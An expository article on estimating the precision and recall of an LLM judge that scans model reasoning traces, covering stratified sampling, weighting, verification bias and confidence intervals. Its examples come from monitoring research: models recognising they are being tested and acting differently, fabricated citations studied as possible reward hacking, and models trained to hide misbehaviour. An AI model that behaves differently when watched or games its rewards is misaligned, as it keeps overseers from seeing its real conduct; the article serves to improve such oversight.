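# Estimating the precision and recall of an LLM judge of reasoning traces from a small stratified sample

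## What do precision and recall say about a judge of reasoning traces?

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes while it works towards an answer or an action. Researchers search traces for particular behaviours, such as a plan to deceive the user or a remark that the task looks like a test, to learn how often each one occurs. A single study can produce tens of thousands of traces, so researchers commonly have a second language model, the judge, read them with a written definition of the target behaviour. The judge flags the traces in which it finds the behaviour and clears the rest. The two standard measures of how well it does this are precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged traces that really show the behaviour. Recall is the share of all traces showing the behaviour that the judge flagged.

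*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) used a judge in this way to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that notices a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, read 3,402 pieces of reasoning by the model Qwen3.5-27B. It saw only the reasoning, not the prompt or the final answer, and had to support each positive verdict with verbatim quotations. It flagged 8.8% of the pieces for remarks that the user meant to evaluate the model, and 10.1% for remarks that the question looked like a test question.

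A word search would take less compute than a judge, but it is too crude. When Donnelly and colleagues searched 38,403 of the same model's outputs for variants of "evaluate" and similar terms, 70% matched. That larger collection mixes its sources in different proportions, so the 70% is not strictly comparable with the judge's 10%, but most of the gap arises because these words also have ordinary uses, such as "evaluate" in algebra. A judge can go by meaning instead. For example, the judge prompt reproduced in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) excludes a model's mere acknowledgement of its task as evidence of evaluation awareness.

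Judges make mistakes too, and people find out how many by reading traces themselves and recording their own verdicts, called hand labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes the human verdict as the truth, which is the usual convention even though people also err. Hand labelling is slow, so published checks are small. At three minutes per trace, 10,000 traces take 500 hours and 300 traces take 15 hours. In the Qwen study, one author labelled 50 traces. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), which concerns models' reasoning about unsolvable mathematics problems, two authors labelled 100.

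### The table behind the measures

In an invented example, a judge searches 10,000 reasoning traces for ones in which the model says that it thinks it is in a test. It flags N1 = 500 traces (the flagged stratum) and clears the other N0 = 9,500 (the cleared stratum). People then draw n1 = 100 traces at random from the flagged stratum and n0 = 200 from the cleared stratum, and label them by hand. They find the behaviour in r1 = 90 of the flagged traces and r0 = 2 of the cleared ones. (In a second version of the example, r0 = 0.) Drawing from each stratum separately guarantees enough flagged traces, since 300 traces drawn at random from the whole set would include only about 15. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, used the same kind of design for its human check of 100 agent runs, half of them flagged by the judge and half cleared.

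The lower-case letters count labelled traces. Precision and recall, however, are properties of the whole set, and they depend on two numbers that nobody knows without labelling everything: R1, the number of traces in the flagged stratum that truly show the behaviour, and R0, the number in the cleared stratum that do. Suppose for the moment that someone did label all 10,000 traces, and that the strata matched the first version of the sample exactly, with the behaviour in 90% of the flagged traces and 1% of the cleared ones. The judge's verdicts and the truth would then form this table, usually known as a confusion table:

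| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | R1 = 450 | 50 | N1 = 500 |
| Judge cleared | R0 = 95 | 9,405 | N0 = 9,500 |
| Total | 545 | 9,455 | 10,000 |

The 50 traces at the upper right are false alarms. The 95 at the lower left are misses, or false negatives. Four measures follow from the table:

- Precision = R1 / N1 = 450 / 500 = 90%.
- Recall = R1 / (R1 + R0) = 450 / 545 = 82.6%.
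- Omission rate = R0 / N0 = 95 / 9,500 = 1%. This is the share of cleared traces that are misses.
- Prevalence = (R1 + R0) / (N1 + N0) = 545 / 10,000 = 5.45%. This is the share of all traces that show the behaviour.

Precision and recall come from information retrieval, the study of search systems. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge describe precision as the probability that a retrieved item is relevant, and recall as the probability that the system retrieves a relevant item. Both have the numerator R1 but different denominators. Medical statisticians call recall "sensitivity", as do Lee and colleagues. Lawyers who search large document collections for evidence call the omission rate "elusion", the term used in Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the documentation of a commercial review product.

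Either measure is easy to maximise if the other is ignored. Flagging all 10,000 traces would give a judge perfect recall but a precision of 5.45%, while flagging a single blatant case would give it perfect precision but almost no recall. Which measure matters more depends on the use. For someone who plans to read every flagged trace, low precision is the main problem because it wastes time. Someone who wants to report that a behaviour is rare needs to know the recall, because misses make any behaviour look rarer than it is.

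Precision and recall together let us calculate the true count from the judge's count. With a precision of 0.90, the 500 flagged traces contain 500 × 0.90 = 450 real cases. Recall is 82.6%, so there are 450 / 0.826 ≈ 545 real cases in total. The judge's raw rate of 5% is therefore slightly below the true rate of 5.45%. If precision and recall are equal, false alarms and misses cancel and the raw rate is correct, even though the judge may be wrong about many individual traces.

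Recall in this sense covers only what a model has written down. A judge is therefore correct to clear a trace in which the model recognised a test but wrote nothing about it. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.3% of cases, against 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. A judge with perfect recall would have reported that fall, even though Opus 4.6 identified evaluations more often when asked afterwards, in 45.5% of cases against 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

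### Why a 1% omission rate can go with 83% recall

In the example, an omission rate of 1% goes with a recall of just under 83%, not 99%. The omission rate divides the 95 misses by the 9,500 cleared traces, nearly all of which never contained the behaviour, whereas one minus recall divides them by the 545 traces that did contain it, which gives 17.4%. The cleared stratum is 19 times the size of the flagged one, so 1% of it is as many traces as 19% of the flagged stratum.

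The omission rate alone does not determine recall. If only 100 of the 500 flagged traces had shown the behaviour, recall would have been 51% with the same 95 misses. If the judge had instead flagged 5,000 traces, 4,500 of them correctly, and cleared the other 5,000 with the same 1% omission rate, it would have missed 50 and had a recall of 98.9%.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give the exact relation. They consider a system that sends some of a model's answers to human review and releases the rest, and they ask what share of the released answers are wrong. In the terms used for traces, their result reads:

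omission rate = prevalence × (1 − recall) / (1 − share flagged)

With the example's numbers, the omission rate is 0.0545 × 0.174 / 0.95, or 1%. The formula multiplies by prevalence, so the omission rate for a rare behaviour can be low even if the judge misses many real cases. A judge that flagged 5% of these traces and missed half the real cases would still have an omission rate below 3%. Gulati and Wunder conclude that residual error rates are a fair way to compare two scoring methods on the same set of answers, but not across sets with different prevalence.

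Estimating recall from the cleared side alone can greatly overstate it, as an example from legal document review shows. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a post on the blog of ACEDS, a trade association for legal document specialists, describes a 2024 comparison by Grossman and four colleagues on 169,000 documents from a real case. They estimated recall from a stratified sample and again by a method that used only an elusion sample, which is drawn from the cleared documents. In one instance the elusion-only estimate was 94% and the stratified estimate was 65%. In another they were 91% and 55%. The post argues against one vendor's method and lists instances in which that method did badly, so these figures show how large the error can get but not how large it usually is.

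*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) has the opposite gap. One author rated 65 transcripts for evaluation awareness by hand, but the analysis counted a transcript as unaware if no judge had flagged it. Ratings used this way can reveal false alarms but not the cases that every judge missed, and recall depends on those misses.

### Why overall agreement misleads

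The simplest way to summarise how a judge compares with human labellers is the share of traces on which they agree. In the example, the judge is right about 450 flagged and 9,405 cleared traces, so agreement is 98.6%. A judge that flags nothing would be right about all 9,455 traces without the behaviour, so its agreement would be 94.6% even though its recall would be zero. Agreement differs by only four percentage points between a fairly good judge and a useless one because traces without the behaviour make up nearly all of the set and are easy to get right.

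Search engineers have long known about this problem. An information retrieval text from Stanford University recommends precision and recall because over 99.9% of documents are normally irrelevant to a given query, so a system can score very well on accuracy by declaring everything irrelevant.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used a judge to decide whether citations written by language models were real or fabricated. In a first check, the judge matched the hand labels on 96% of 50 citations, passing the 90% threshold Naboulsi had set in advance. But only six of the 50 were fabricated, so a judge that always answered "real" would have scored 88%. The difference was four citations, too few to rule out chance. Naboulsi then labelled 150 citations from a sample that deliberately included more fabrications. The judge caught 78% of the 73 fabrications in it. The 78%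 is much more informative than the 96%, but it does not mean that the judge had got worse, because the two samples came from different material.

Some researchers report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a judge with an automatic check of whether agents' answers rested on the evidence they had gathered. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but kappa was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge said yes to 6.4% of the answers and the automatic check to 20.9%, and two independent raters with those rates would agree about 75% of the time. Kappa can show that high agreement is mostly due to chance, but it does not separate misses from false alarms.

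Agreement also depends on the mix of flagged and cleared traces in the sample. In the Qwen study, the human labeller confirmed 32 of 35 flagged traces and found nothing in the 15 cleared ones, so the labeller and the judge agreed on 47 of 50, or 94%. With 15 flagged and 35 cleared traces, the same judge with the same error rates would have had about 97% agreement. Recall also depends on this mix, so researchers need to weight the labels from the two strata before computing it.

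Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) observe in *Catching One in Five* that researchers almost always report a judge's agreement with people but seldom report its recall. They examined an automatic quality gate on a food-ordering assistant. In 100 test conversations, the gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Much of the fault lay in the software around the judge. The gate responded only to crashes and failed hard checks, and ignored the judge's written remarks, many of which described real problems. Recall is a property of whatever produces the final verdict, which here was the gate.

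### Sampling error and confidence intervals

The discussion so far has assumed that the true counts are known. In practice people know only the labelled sample, whose counts vary from one random draw to another because of sampling error. If the cleared stratum contains 95 misses, a sample of 200 from it will contain two on average, but about 13% of such samples will contain none and about 14% will contain four or more. Both versions of the running example, r0 = 2 and r0 = 0, could therefore easily come from the same judge and traces.

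A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure designed so that, over many repeated samples from the same traces, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The 95% describes the procedure, since any single interval either contains the true value or does not. Zhang and colleagues found in one batch that the gate had caught 2 of 9 recurring problems, a recall of 22%, with an interval from 6.3% to 54.7%. Lee and colleagues complain that evaluations with LLM judges typically come with no interval.

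Coverage is how often a procedure's intervals contain the true value, and it can fall below the stated 95%. For example, a procedure might report an omission rate of exactly 0%, with no margin, whenever the sample contains no misses. If the stratum contains 95 misses, this happens in about 13% of samples, and the interval is wrong every time. The procedure's coverage therefore cannot exceed about 87%.

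A two-sided 95% interval has a lower and an upper limit and usually allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A one-sided 95% limit puts the whole 5% at one end, which brings that limit closer to the estimate and leaves the other end open. It suits a question where the concern is in one direction, such as how low recall might be or how high the omission rate might be. For the gate that caught none of 23 defects, Zhang and colleagues give a one-sided upper limit on recall of 13% and a two-sided interval from 0% to 14.3%. The two figures come from different approximations, and the method behind the 14.3% would give a one-sided limit of 10.5%.

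## Why must the labels be weighted before recall is computed?

In the running example, people label one in five of the flagged traces but only about one in 48 of the cleared ones. A case the judge missed is therefore much less likely to enter the sample than one it flagged. Adding up the labelled cases without weighting them gives too few misses and overstates recall.

The labellers could avoid unequal rates by taking one simple random sample, in which every trace has the same chance of selection. But if the behaviour is rare, most of the labels would go to traces that do not show it, about 284 of 300 in this case. The sample would contain only about 15 flagged traces, so changing the label on one of them would move the estimate of precision by nearly seven percentage points. Collecting 100 flagged traces this way would take about 2,000 labels, or 100 hours of work instead of 15. For a rarer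 behaviour that appears in one trace in 1,000, 74% of random samples of 300 would contain no cases.

Sampling the two strata separately avoids this, but in the example it mostly improves the estimate of precision. Recall is no easier to estimate, because the 200 cleared traces in the separate samples contain two misses on average, while a simple random sample of 300 traces would include about 285 cleared traces and about three misses. The labels need weights however they are divided between the strata.

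### From sample counts to recall

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives the estimators for search systems, where the retrieved and unretrieved documents correspond to flagged and cleared traces. The share of labelled flagged traces that show the behaviour, r1/n1, estimates the share in the whole flagged stratum. Multiplying it by the size of the stratum gives an estimate of R1, and the same step on the cleared side gives an estimate of R0:

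- Estimated R1 = N1 × r1 / n1 = 500 × 90 / 100 = 450.
- Estimated R0 = N0 × r0 / n0 = 9,500 × 2 / 200 = 95.
- Estimated recall = 450 / (450 + 95) = 82.6%.

The same calculation can start from the individual labels. Each labelled flagged trace stands for 500/100 = 5 traces in the whole set, and each labelled cleared trace stands for 9,500/200 = 47.5. These numbers are the design weights. The 90 correctly flagged traces count for 90 × 5 = 450 traces, and the two misses count for 2 × 47.5 = 95.

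Without weights, recall would be 90/92, or 97.8%, suggesting that the judge misses about one case in 46. Weighting gives a better estimate of more than one in six. The sample contains 45 flagged cases for every miss, but each miss carries 9.5 times the weight of a flagged case, so the whole set contains only about 4.7 flagged cases for every miss. Recall depends only on the ratio of the weights, so weights of 1 and 9.5 would give the same recall as the full weights. The full weights are needed to estimate the number of cases in the whole set.

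Raw recall depends on how people divided their labels as well as on the judge. The table shows what they would find on average with four divisions, if the judge always had a precision of 90% and an omission rate of 1%.

| Flagged traces labelled | Cleared traces labelled | Flagged cases found | Misses found | Raw recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 180 | 1 | 99.4% | 82.6% |
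| 100 | 200 | 90 | 2 | 97.8% | 82.6% |
| 100 | 1,900 | 90 | 19 | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| 20 | 1,900 | 18 | 19 | 48.6% | 82.6% |

Raw recall is correct only in the third row, where people label one trace in five from both strata and all the weights are equal. In the last row, they label a larger share of the cleared stratum than of the flagged one, and raw recall is far too low.

Other measures that combine the two strata need the same weights. The behaviour appears in 92 of the 300 labelled traces, or 31%, but its estimated prevalence in the whole set is 5.45%. The judge is right about 288 of the 300, or 96%, while its estimated agreement over the whole set is 98.6%.

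Webber also writes the estimator as 1 / (1 + R0/R1), using the estimated counts. This gives the same value, because 95/450 is 0.211 and 1/1.211 is 82.6%. The uncertainty of the result is easier to work out in this form because the estimate of R1 appears only once, and the estimates of R0 and R1 vary independently, since they come from separate samples.

### When precision needs weights

Precision depends only on the flagged stratum. If the labelled traces are a simple random sample from that stratum, they all have the same weight, which cancels: (5 × 90) / (5 × 100) = 90/100. The omission rate needs no weights for the same reason.

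Precision also needs weighting if the labellers divide the flagged stratum further and sample the parts at different rates. Suppose the judge also reports its confidence, and was confident about 400 of its 500 flags and unsure about 100. The labellers read 50 traces from each group and find the behaviour in 49 of the confident flags and 29 of the unsure ones. Raw precision is 78%. But each confident flag in the sample stands for eight traces and each unsure one for two, so the estimated number of real cases is 8 × 49 + 2 × 29 = 450, and precision is 90%. Webber's general rule is to estimate the number of cases in each subgroup separately and then add the estimates. Dividing a stratum this way makes the result more accurate if the behaviour is more common in some subgroups than in others.

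Precision also needs weights when researchers reuse old labels to assess a new judge. A label's weight depends on how its trace was sampled, so a new verdict doesn't change it. Suppose a revised judge flags 95 of the 100 labelled traces that the old judge had flagged, 88 of them correctly, and three of the 200 that the old judge had cleared, one of them correctly. Its raw precision is 89/98, or 91%. The weighted estimate is (88 × 5 + 1 × 47.5) / (95 × 5 + 3 × 47.5) = 487.5/617.5, or 79%. The two false alarms among the previously cleared traces hardly affect the raw figure, but they represent 95 traces in the whole set.

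All these calculations assume that the labelled traces were drawn at random within each group. If a labeller instead chose the flagged traces with the most striking quotations, a design weight cannot correct for this, because it only accounts for how many traces people labelled in each group.

### Three ways to draw the sample

The confusion table in the previous section has the judge's verdicts as its rows and the truth as its columns. Precision and the omission rate are shares of a row, while recall and specificity are shares of a column. Specificity is the share of traces without the behaviour that were cleared by the judge, which in the example is 9,405/9,455, or 99.5%.

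Sampling by verdict fixes how many traces come from each row. Shares within a row stay correct, but the balance between rows reflects the labellers' choice, which distorts every share of a column, including recall. Sampling by known truth instead keeps the shares of a column correct and distorts the shares of a row. For example, researchers might plant the behaviour in 100 traces, take another 100 known to be free of it, and run the judge on all 200. The share of planted cases it flags is its recall on those cases, and the share of clean traces it clears is its specificity.

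| How the traces are drawn | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole set | Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Separately by judge verdict | Direct | Needs weights | Needs weights |
| Separately by known truth | Needs the prevalence | Direct | Direct |

Precision measured on planted cases can be badly misleading. With equal numbers of planted and clean traces, the example judge would have a precision of over 99%, because half the traces contain the behaviour. The precision to expect in ordinary use follows from

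precision = prevalence × recall / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

At the example's prevalence of 5.45%, the judge's precision is 90%. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the same recall and specificity give a precision of only 44%, because the number of real cases falls by a factor of 11 while the number of false alarms hardly changes.

Planting does make recall easier to measure, because a researcher who plants 100 cases can use all of them, whereas labeling 200 traces from the cleared stratum may reveal two misses or none. But the result applies only to cases like the planted ones. If a model's natural remarks about being tested are vaguer than the remarks the researcher wrote, the judge will miss more of them.

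Some behaviours, such as inventing citations, also cannot be planted usefully. Naboulsi considered a proposal by Roth and colleagues to build detectable opportunities for cheating into test environments, so that a program can verify whether a model took them. But any model asked for a source can make one up without a planted opportunity, and no check inside the environment can establish whether the source exists, because that requires searching the published literature. Naboulsi therefore had to audit the judge's verdicts afterwards.

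### Verification bias

Medical researchers call the error in raw recall verification bias. To measure how well a diagnostic test works, they compare its results with those of a more reliable procedure, such as a biopsy. Biopsies are expensive and carry risks, so doctors order them for most patients who test positive and few who test negative. If researchers analyse only the patients who had a biopsy, they leave out most of the cases that the test missed, so sensitivity (recall) comes out too high. They also leave out most of the healthy patients who tested negative, so specificity comes out too low.

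In the running example, raw recall is 97.8% instead of the weighted 82.6%. The judge cleared 198 of the 208 labelled traces without the behaviour, so raw specificity is 95.2% instead of the weighted 99.5%.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a standard correction in 1983. It calculates the share of biopsied patients who have the disease, separately for positive and negative test results, and applies each share to all patients with that result. With two possible results, this is the same calculation as N1 × r1/n1 and N0 × r0/n0.

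The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the decision to verify is unrelated to whether the patient is ill. This is often doubtful in a hospital, since a doctor may order a biopsy after a negative test because the patient has worrying symptoms. The correction can allow for such symptoms if someone recorded them. People who label traces can make the assumption true by drawing the cleared traces at random.

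If a labeller searches for misses, the labelled traces are no longer a random sample of all cleared traces. Suppose that 1,900 of the 9,500 cleared traces contain the word "test", and that 76 of the 95 misses are among them. A labeller who reads 200 traces with the word will find eight misses on average. Treating these 200 as a random sample of all cleared traces would give an estimate of 8 × 47.5 = 380 misses and a recall of 54%. The 200 traces represent only the 1,900 that contain the word, so each should have a weight of 9.5, which gives the correct figure of 76 misses for that group. The search is still useful if the labeller also samples the other 7,600 cleared traces and weights the two groups separately.

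### Why weighted recall is still slightly biased

Weighting removes the distortion from unequal sampling rates, but the weighted estimate of recall is still biased. Webber gives an example where the remaining bias is large. A search retrieves 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and leaves 100,000 unretrieved, 3,000 of them relevant. True recall is 1,000/4,000, or 0.25. Assessors check 100 documents from each segment. The mean estimate of recall, over all the samples they might draw, is 0.31.

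The estimated number of missed documents is correct on average, but the recall estimate is biased because that number is in its denominator. The sample of 100 unretrieved documents contains three relevant ones on average, and each stands for 1,000. If the retrieved sample is typical and the assessors find exactly three, they estimate recall at 0.25. If they find two, the estimate rises to 0.33, but if they find four, it falls only to 0.20. Finding one too few therefore raises the estimate more than finding one too many lowers it. In about 5% of samples, the assessors find none and estimate recall at 1.

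Webber finds that the bias grows as relevant documents become rarer, samples get smaller and recall falls. The bias is minor in the running example: if true recall is 82.6%, the mean estimate is about 84%. Chance has a much larger effect on any single sample, since finding one miss instead of two would raise the estimate to 90%, and finding three would lower it to 76%.

The bias matters more when researchers combine several small checks. If ten teams each drew a sample like Webber's and averaged their recall estimates, the average would tend towards 0.31, and adding more teams would not correct it. If they instead pooled their counts and calculated recall once, the result would usually be much closer to 0.25.

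### Weighting in two published checks

Readers cannot always tell whether a published recall figure is weighted. In Naboulsi's larger check of the citation judge, for example, an automatic verifier first looked up each citation in literature databases, and the judge examined only those that the verifier had not confirmed. Naboulsi drew the 150 citations for the check from four strata and describes the resulting accuracy, 71.9%, as design-weighted, but does not describe the recall of 78.1% (interval 67.3% to 86.0%) that way.

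The recall figure appears to come from raw counts. It equals 57/73, where 73 is the number of fabrications in the sample. Naboulsi also reports that the judge was right about 57 citations that a judge always answering "real" would have got wrong, and these must be the fabrications it caught. The interval matches the standard Wilson interval for a simple proportion of 57 out of 73. Webber warns against treating recall as a simple proportion when the strata have different sampling rates. In his simulations, intervals built on that assumption contained the true recall too rarely, and how often they contained it varied greatly from case to case.

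Weighting would probably lower the figure. Naboulsi gives the results for three of the four strata:

- Of 60 citations that the judge called fabricated, 48 were.
- Of 45 that the judge called real, 43 were.
- Of 20 that the verifier had confirmed and the judge had never seen, eight were fabricated.

If the two errors among the 45 were both fabrications, raw recall over these three strata is 48/58, or 83%. The verifier had confirmed 8,860 citations, so if the sample came from the whole collection, each of those 20 labels stands for 443 citations. The judge called about 13,700 citations fabricated, so each of those 60 labels stands for about 230. Weights of this size lower recall over the three strata to about 73%. Naboulsi does not give the counts for the fourth stratum, so readers cannot calculate weighted recall for the full sample.

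The check also shows why people should label some traces or citations that nobody suspects. If Naboulsi had left out the citations that the verifier had confirmed, eight of the 16 missed fabrications would have disappeared from the count, and raw recall would have been 57/65, or 88%. Because the check included confirmed citations, Naboulsi sent 6,852 of them to the judge after all, and it called 27% fabricated.

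*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) checked a judge that read models' descriptions of their own hidden behaviour. The researchers had trained models to misbehave in specific circumstances, for instance by giving false answers to trivia questions, and then trained a small add-on to make each model report what it had learned. The judge sorted the correct reports into broad ones, which describe a general tendency such as saying untrue things, and narrow ones, which only repeat details of the training examples. Six independent raters reviewed reports of both kinds. They agreed with about 30% of the judge's "broad" verdicts and reclassified seven of 110 reports it had called narrow as broad.

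In the terms used for traces, the judge had a precision of about 30% and an omission rate of 6.4%. Recall also depends on the relative sizes of the broad and narrow groups. If the judge had put equal numbers of reports in each, its recall for broad reports would be 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.064), or 82%. If the narrow group were five times as large as the broad group, recall would be 49%.

The sizes of the groups also affect the corrected totals. The raters would reject 70% of broad reports and reclassify 6.4% of narrow reports as broad, so their corrections would increase the number of broad reports if the narrow group were more than about 11 times as large as the broad one. Kutsyk and Zieliński conclude that the corrections can only reduce this number, but that is true only below that ratio.

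## Why use Wilson or Jeffreys intervals for a proportion such as precision?

In the running example, precision (90 out of 100) and the omission rate (2 out of 200) are simple proportions and need no weights. The Wald interval, the one in most textbooks, is among the worst confidence intervals for a proportion. The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals take little more work to compute and contain the true value about as often as they should.

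For 90 out of 100, five common methods give these 95% intervals for precision:

| Interval | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 84.1% | 95.9% | 11.8 |
| Wilson | 82.6% | 94.5% | 11.9 |
| Jeffreys | 83.0% | 94.8% | 11.8 |
| Agresti–Coull | 82.3% | 94.6% | 12.3 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 82.4% | 95.1% | 12.7 |

The limits differ by less than two percentage points here. The choice matters more with fewer labels or when the proportion is close to 0 or 1, as omission rates usually are.

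### The textbook interval and its failures

Let p be the true proportion and p̂ = r/n the proportion in the sample. The Wald interval is

p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The square root is the estimated standard error, which measures how far p̂ typically falls from p. For 90 out of 100 it is 0.03, so the interval extends 5.9 percentage points either side of 90%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, according to which p̂ follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution if the sample is large enough.

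The Wald interval has no width if the labellers find the behaviour in every trace or in none, because the estimated standard error is then zero. In the Qwen study, none of the 15 cleared traces showed the behaviour, so the Wald interval for the omission rate runs from 0% to 0%. For that study's precision of 32 out of 35, the interval runs from 82.2% to 100.7%, which includes impossible values.

The coverage of the Wald interval is also erratic. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated it exactly in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*. For a true proportion of 0.005, coverage rises slowly with the sample size to 94.5% at n = 591, then drops to 79.2% at n = 592. An omission rate of 0.5% is plausible for a judge, so someone who labelled 592 cleared traces could get an interval with this low coverage.

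One extra trace can do this because the number of cases in a sample is a whole number. With p = 0.005 and n near 592, about 15% of samples contain exactly one case. The upper Wald limit for one case is roughly 2.96/n, which is just above 0.005 at n = 591 and just below it at n = 592. The intervals from all these samples therefore miss the true value once n reaches 592. The 5% of samples with no cases give intervals that miss it at both sizes. Coverage climbs back to 94.8% at n = 953, then falls to 85.2% at n = 954, when the intervals from samples with two cases start to miss the true value.

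Tiny changes in p have a similar effect. With n = 100, Brown and colleagues give a coverage of 95.2% for p = 0.106 but 91.1% for p = 0.107. The Wald formula treats a proportion and its complement alike, so these figures also hold for precisions of 89.4% and 89.3%, which are very close to the running example. A sample of 100 labelled traces is too small to distinguish between these two precisions.

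The Wald interval's coverage can fall below the nominal level even when the interval meets the condition in many textbooks, that np and n(1 − p), the expected numbers of successes and failures, are both at least 5 or 10. With p = 0.5 and n = 40, both numbers are 20, yet coverage is only 91.9%, lower than the 95.1% at n = 17. The user also cannot check the condition, since p is unknown.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, with 100 data points, nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It recommends Wilson intervals or Bayesian intervals from the same family as Jeffreys intervals.

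### The Wilson interval

The Wald interval uses a standard error calculated from p̂, as if the sample proportion were the true one. In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed calculating it from each candidate value of p instead. A candidate belongs in the interval if p̂ lies within z of its standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n)

This is the score test, and the Wilson interval is the set of all values of p that pass it. Squaring both sides and collecting the terms gives a quadratic inequality in p:

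(1 + z²/n) p² − (2p̂ + z²/n) p + p̂² ≤ 0

The coefficient of p² is positive, so the inequality holds between the two roots, which are the limits of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 0.9 and n = 100, the inequality is 1.0384p² − 1.8384p + 0.81 ≤ 0, and its roots are 0.826 and 0.945.

The interval extends 7.4 points below 90% but only 4.5 points above it, because a sample proportion varies less when the true proportion is near 1 than when it is closer to 0.5. Both endpoints are 1.96 standard errors from the sample result of 90%, but the standard error is 3.8 points if true precision is 82.6% and only 2.3 points if it is 94.5%.

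The Wilson limits also stay between 0 and 1, because p(1 − p) is negative outside that range and the square on the left of the squared inequality cannot be less than a negative number. For the 32 out of 35 flagged traces in the Qwen study, the Wilson interval is 77.6% to 97.0%. Its lower limit is nearly five percentage points below the Wald limit, so a reader who relied on the Wald interval would think too highly of the judge.

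Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, point out that the midpoint of the Wilson interval is a weighted average of p̂ and 1/2:

midpoint = p̂ × n/(n + z²) + 1/2 × z²/(n + z²)

In the example, 1/2 has a weight of 3.7%, which moves the midpoint from 90% to 88.5%. The weight shrinks as the sample grows. The Wald interval is often no narrower than the Wilson interval, so its main fault is its position. For any sample size, the Wilson interval is narrower whenever p̂ is between 0.15 and 0.85. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a text classification example in which the Wald interval is 0.843 to 0.917 and the Wilson interval is 0.838 to 0.912, almost the same width but half a percentage point lower.

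This observation led Agresti and Coull to a simpler method for teaching. Since z² is close to 4, the midpoint is close to (r + 2)/(n + 4). They therefore add two successes and two failures to the sample and apply the Wald formula to the new counts:

p̃ ± z √(p̃(1 − p̃)/(n + 4)), with p̃ = (r + 2)/(n + 4)

Adding two successes and two failures to 90 out of 100 gives 92 out of 104 and an interval of 82.3% to 94.6%. This method, now called the Agresti–Coull interval, never gives a narrower interval than Wilson's if both use the same midpoint.

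### The Jeffreys interval

The Jeffreys interval comes from Bayesian statistics, which gives the unknown p a probability distribution. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which represents what is known about p before seeing the labels, and multiplies it by the probability of the observed labels to get a posterior distribution.

For a proportion, the usual priors are beta distributions. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1). The probability of r successes in n draws is proportional to p^r (1 − p)^(n−r). Multiplying the two adds the exponents:

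p^(r+a−1) (1 − p)^(n−r+b−1)

This is another beta distribution, Beta(r + a, n − r + b). The prior has the same effect as adding a successes and b failures to the sample.

Harold Jeffreys proposed a general rule for choosing a prior when little is known in advance. The rule gives equivalent results on the proportion scale and on other scales, such as log-odds. For a proportion, the prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), which adds half a success and half a failure to the observed counts. After r successes in n trials, the posterior is Beta(r + 1/2, n − r + 1/2), and the 95% Jeffreys interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. With r = 90 and n = 100, the posterior is Beta(90.5, 10.5), and the interval is 0.830 to 0.948. These limits have no simple formula, but the spreadsheet functions BETA.INV(0.025, 90.5, 10.5) and BETA.INV(0.975, 90.5, 10.5) compute them.

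The Jeffreys interval needs a special rule when r = 0 or r = n. If r = 0, the 2.5% point of the posterior is slightly above zero, so the interval would exclude zero even though the sample contained no cases. If the true proportion were close enough to zero, nearly every sample would have r = 0 and give an interval that lies above the true value, so coverage would fall towards zero. Brown and colleagues therefore set the lower limit to 0 when r = 0 and the upper limit to 1 when r = n.

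The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), is also common. It treats all values of p as equally likely and adds one success and one failure to the observed counts. The sample code in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* uses it. For 90 successes out of 100, it gives an interval of 82.5% to 94.4%, almost the same as Wilson. Webber warns that the uniform prior can pull the estimate too far towards one half when the sample is small and the proportion is extreme. Jeffreys is therefore the safer default for a rare behaviour in the cleared stratum.

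Bayesians interpret the 95% Jeffreys interval as having a 95% probability of containing p, given the prior. Readers who do not accept the prior can still use the interval because its coverage over repeated samples is good.

### Coverage and width compared

Webber gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals at n = 20, averaged over all values of the true proportion. Wald averages 85.1%, Wilson 95.3%, Jeffreys 95.1% and Clopper–Pearson 97.7%. Agresti and Coull made the same comparison at other sample sizes, without Jeffreys:

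| Labelled traces | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
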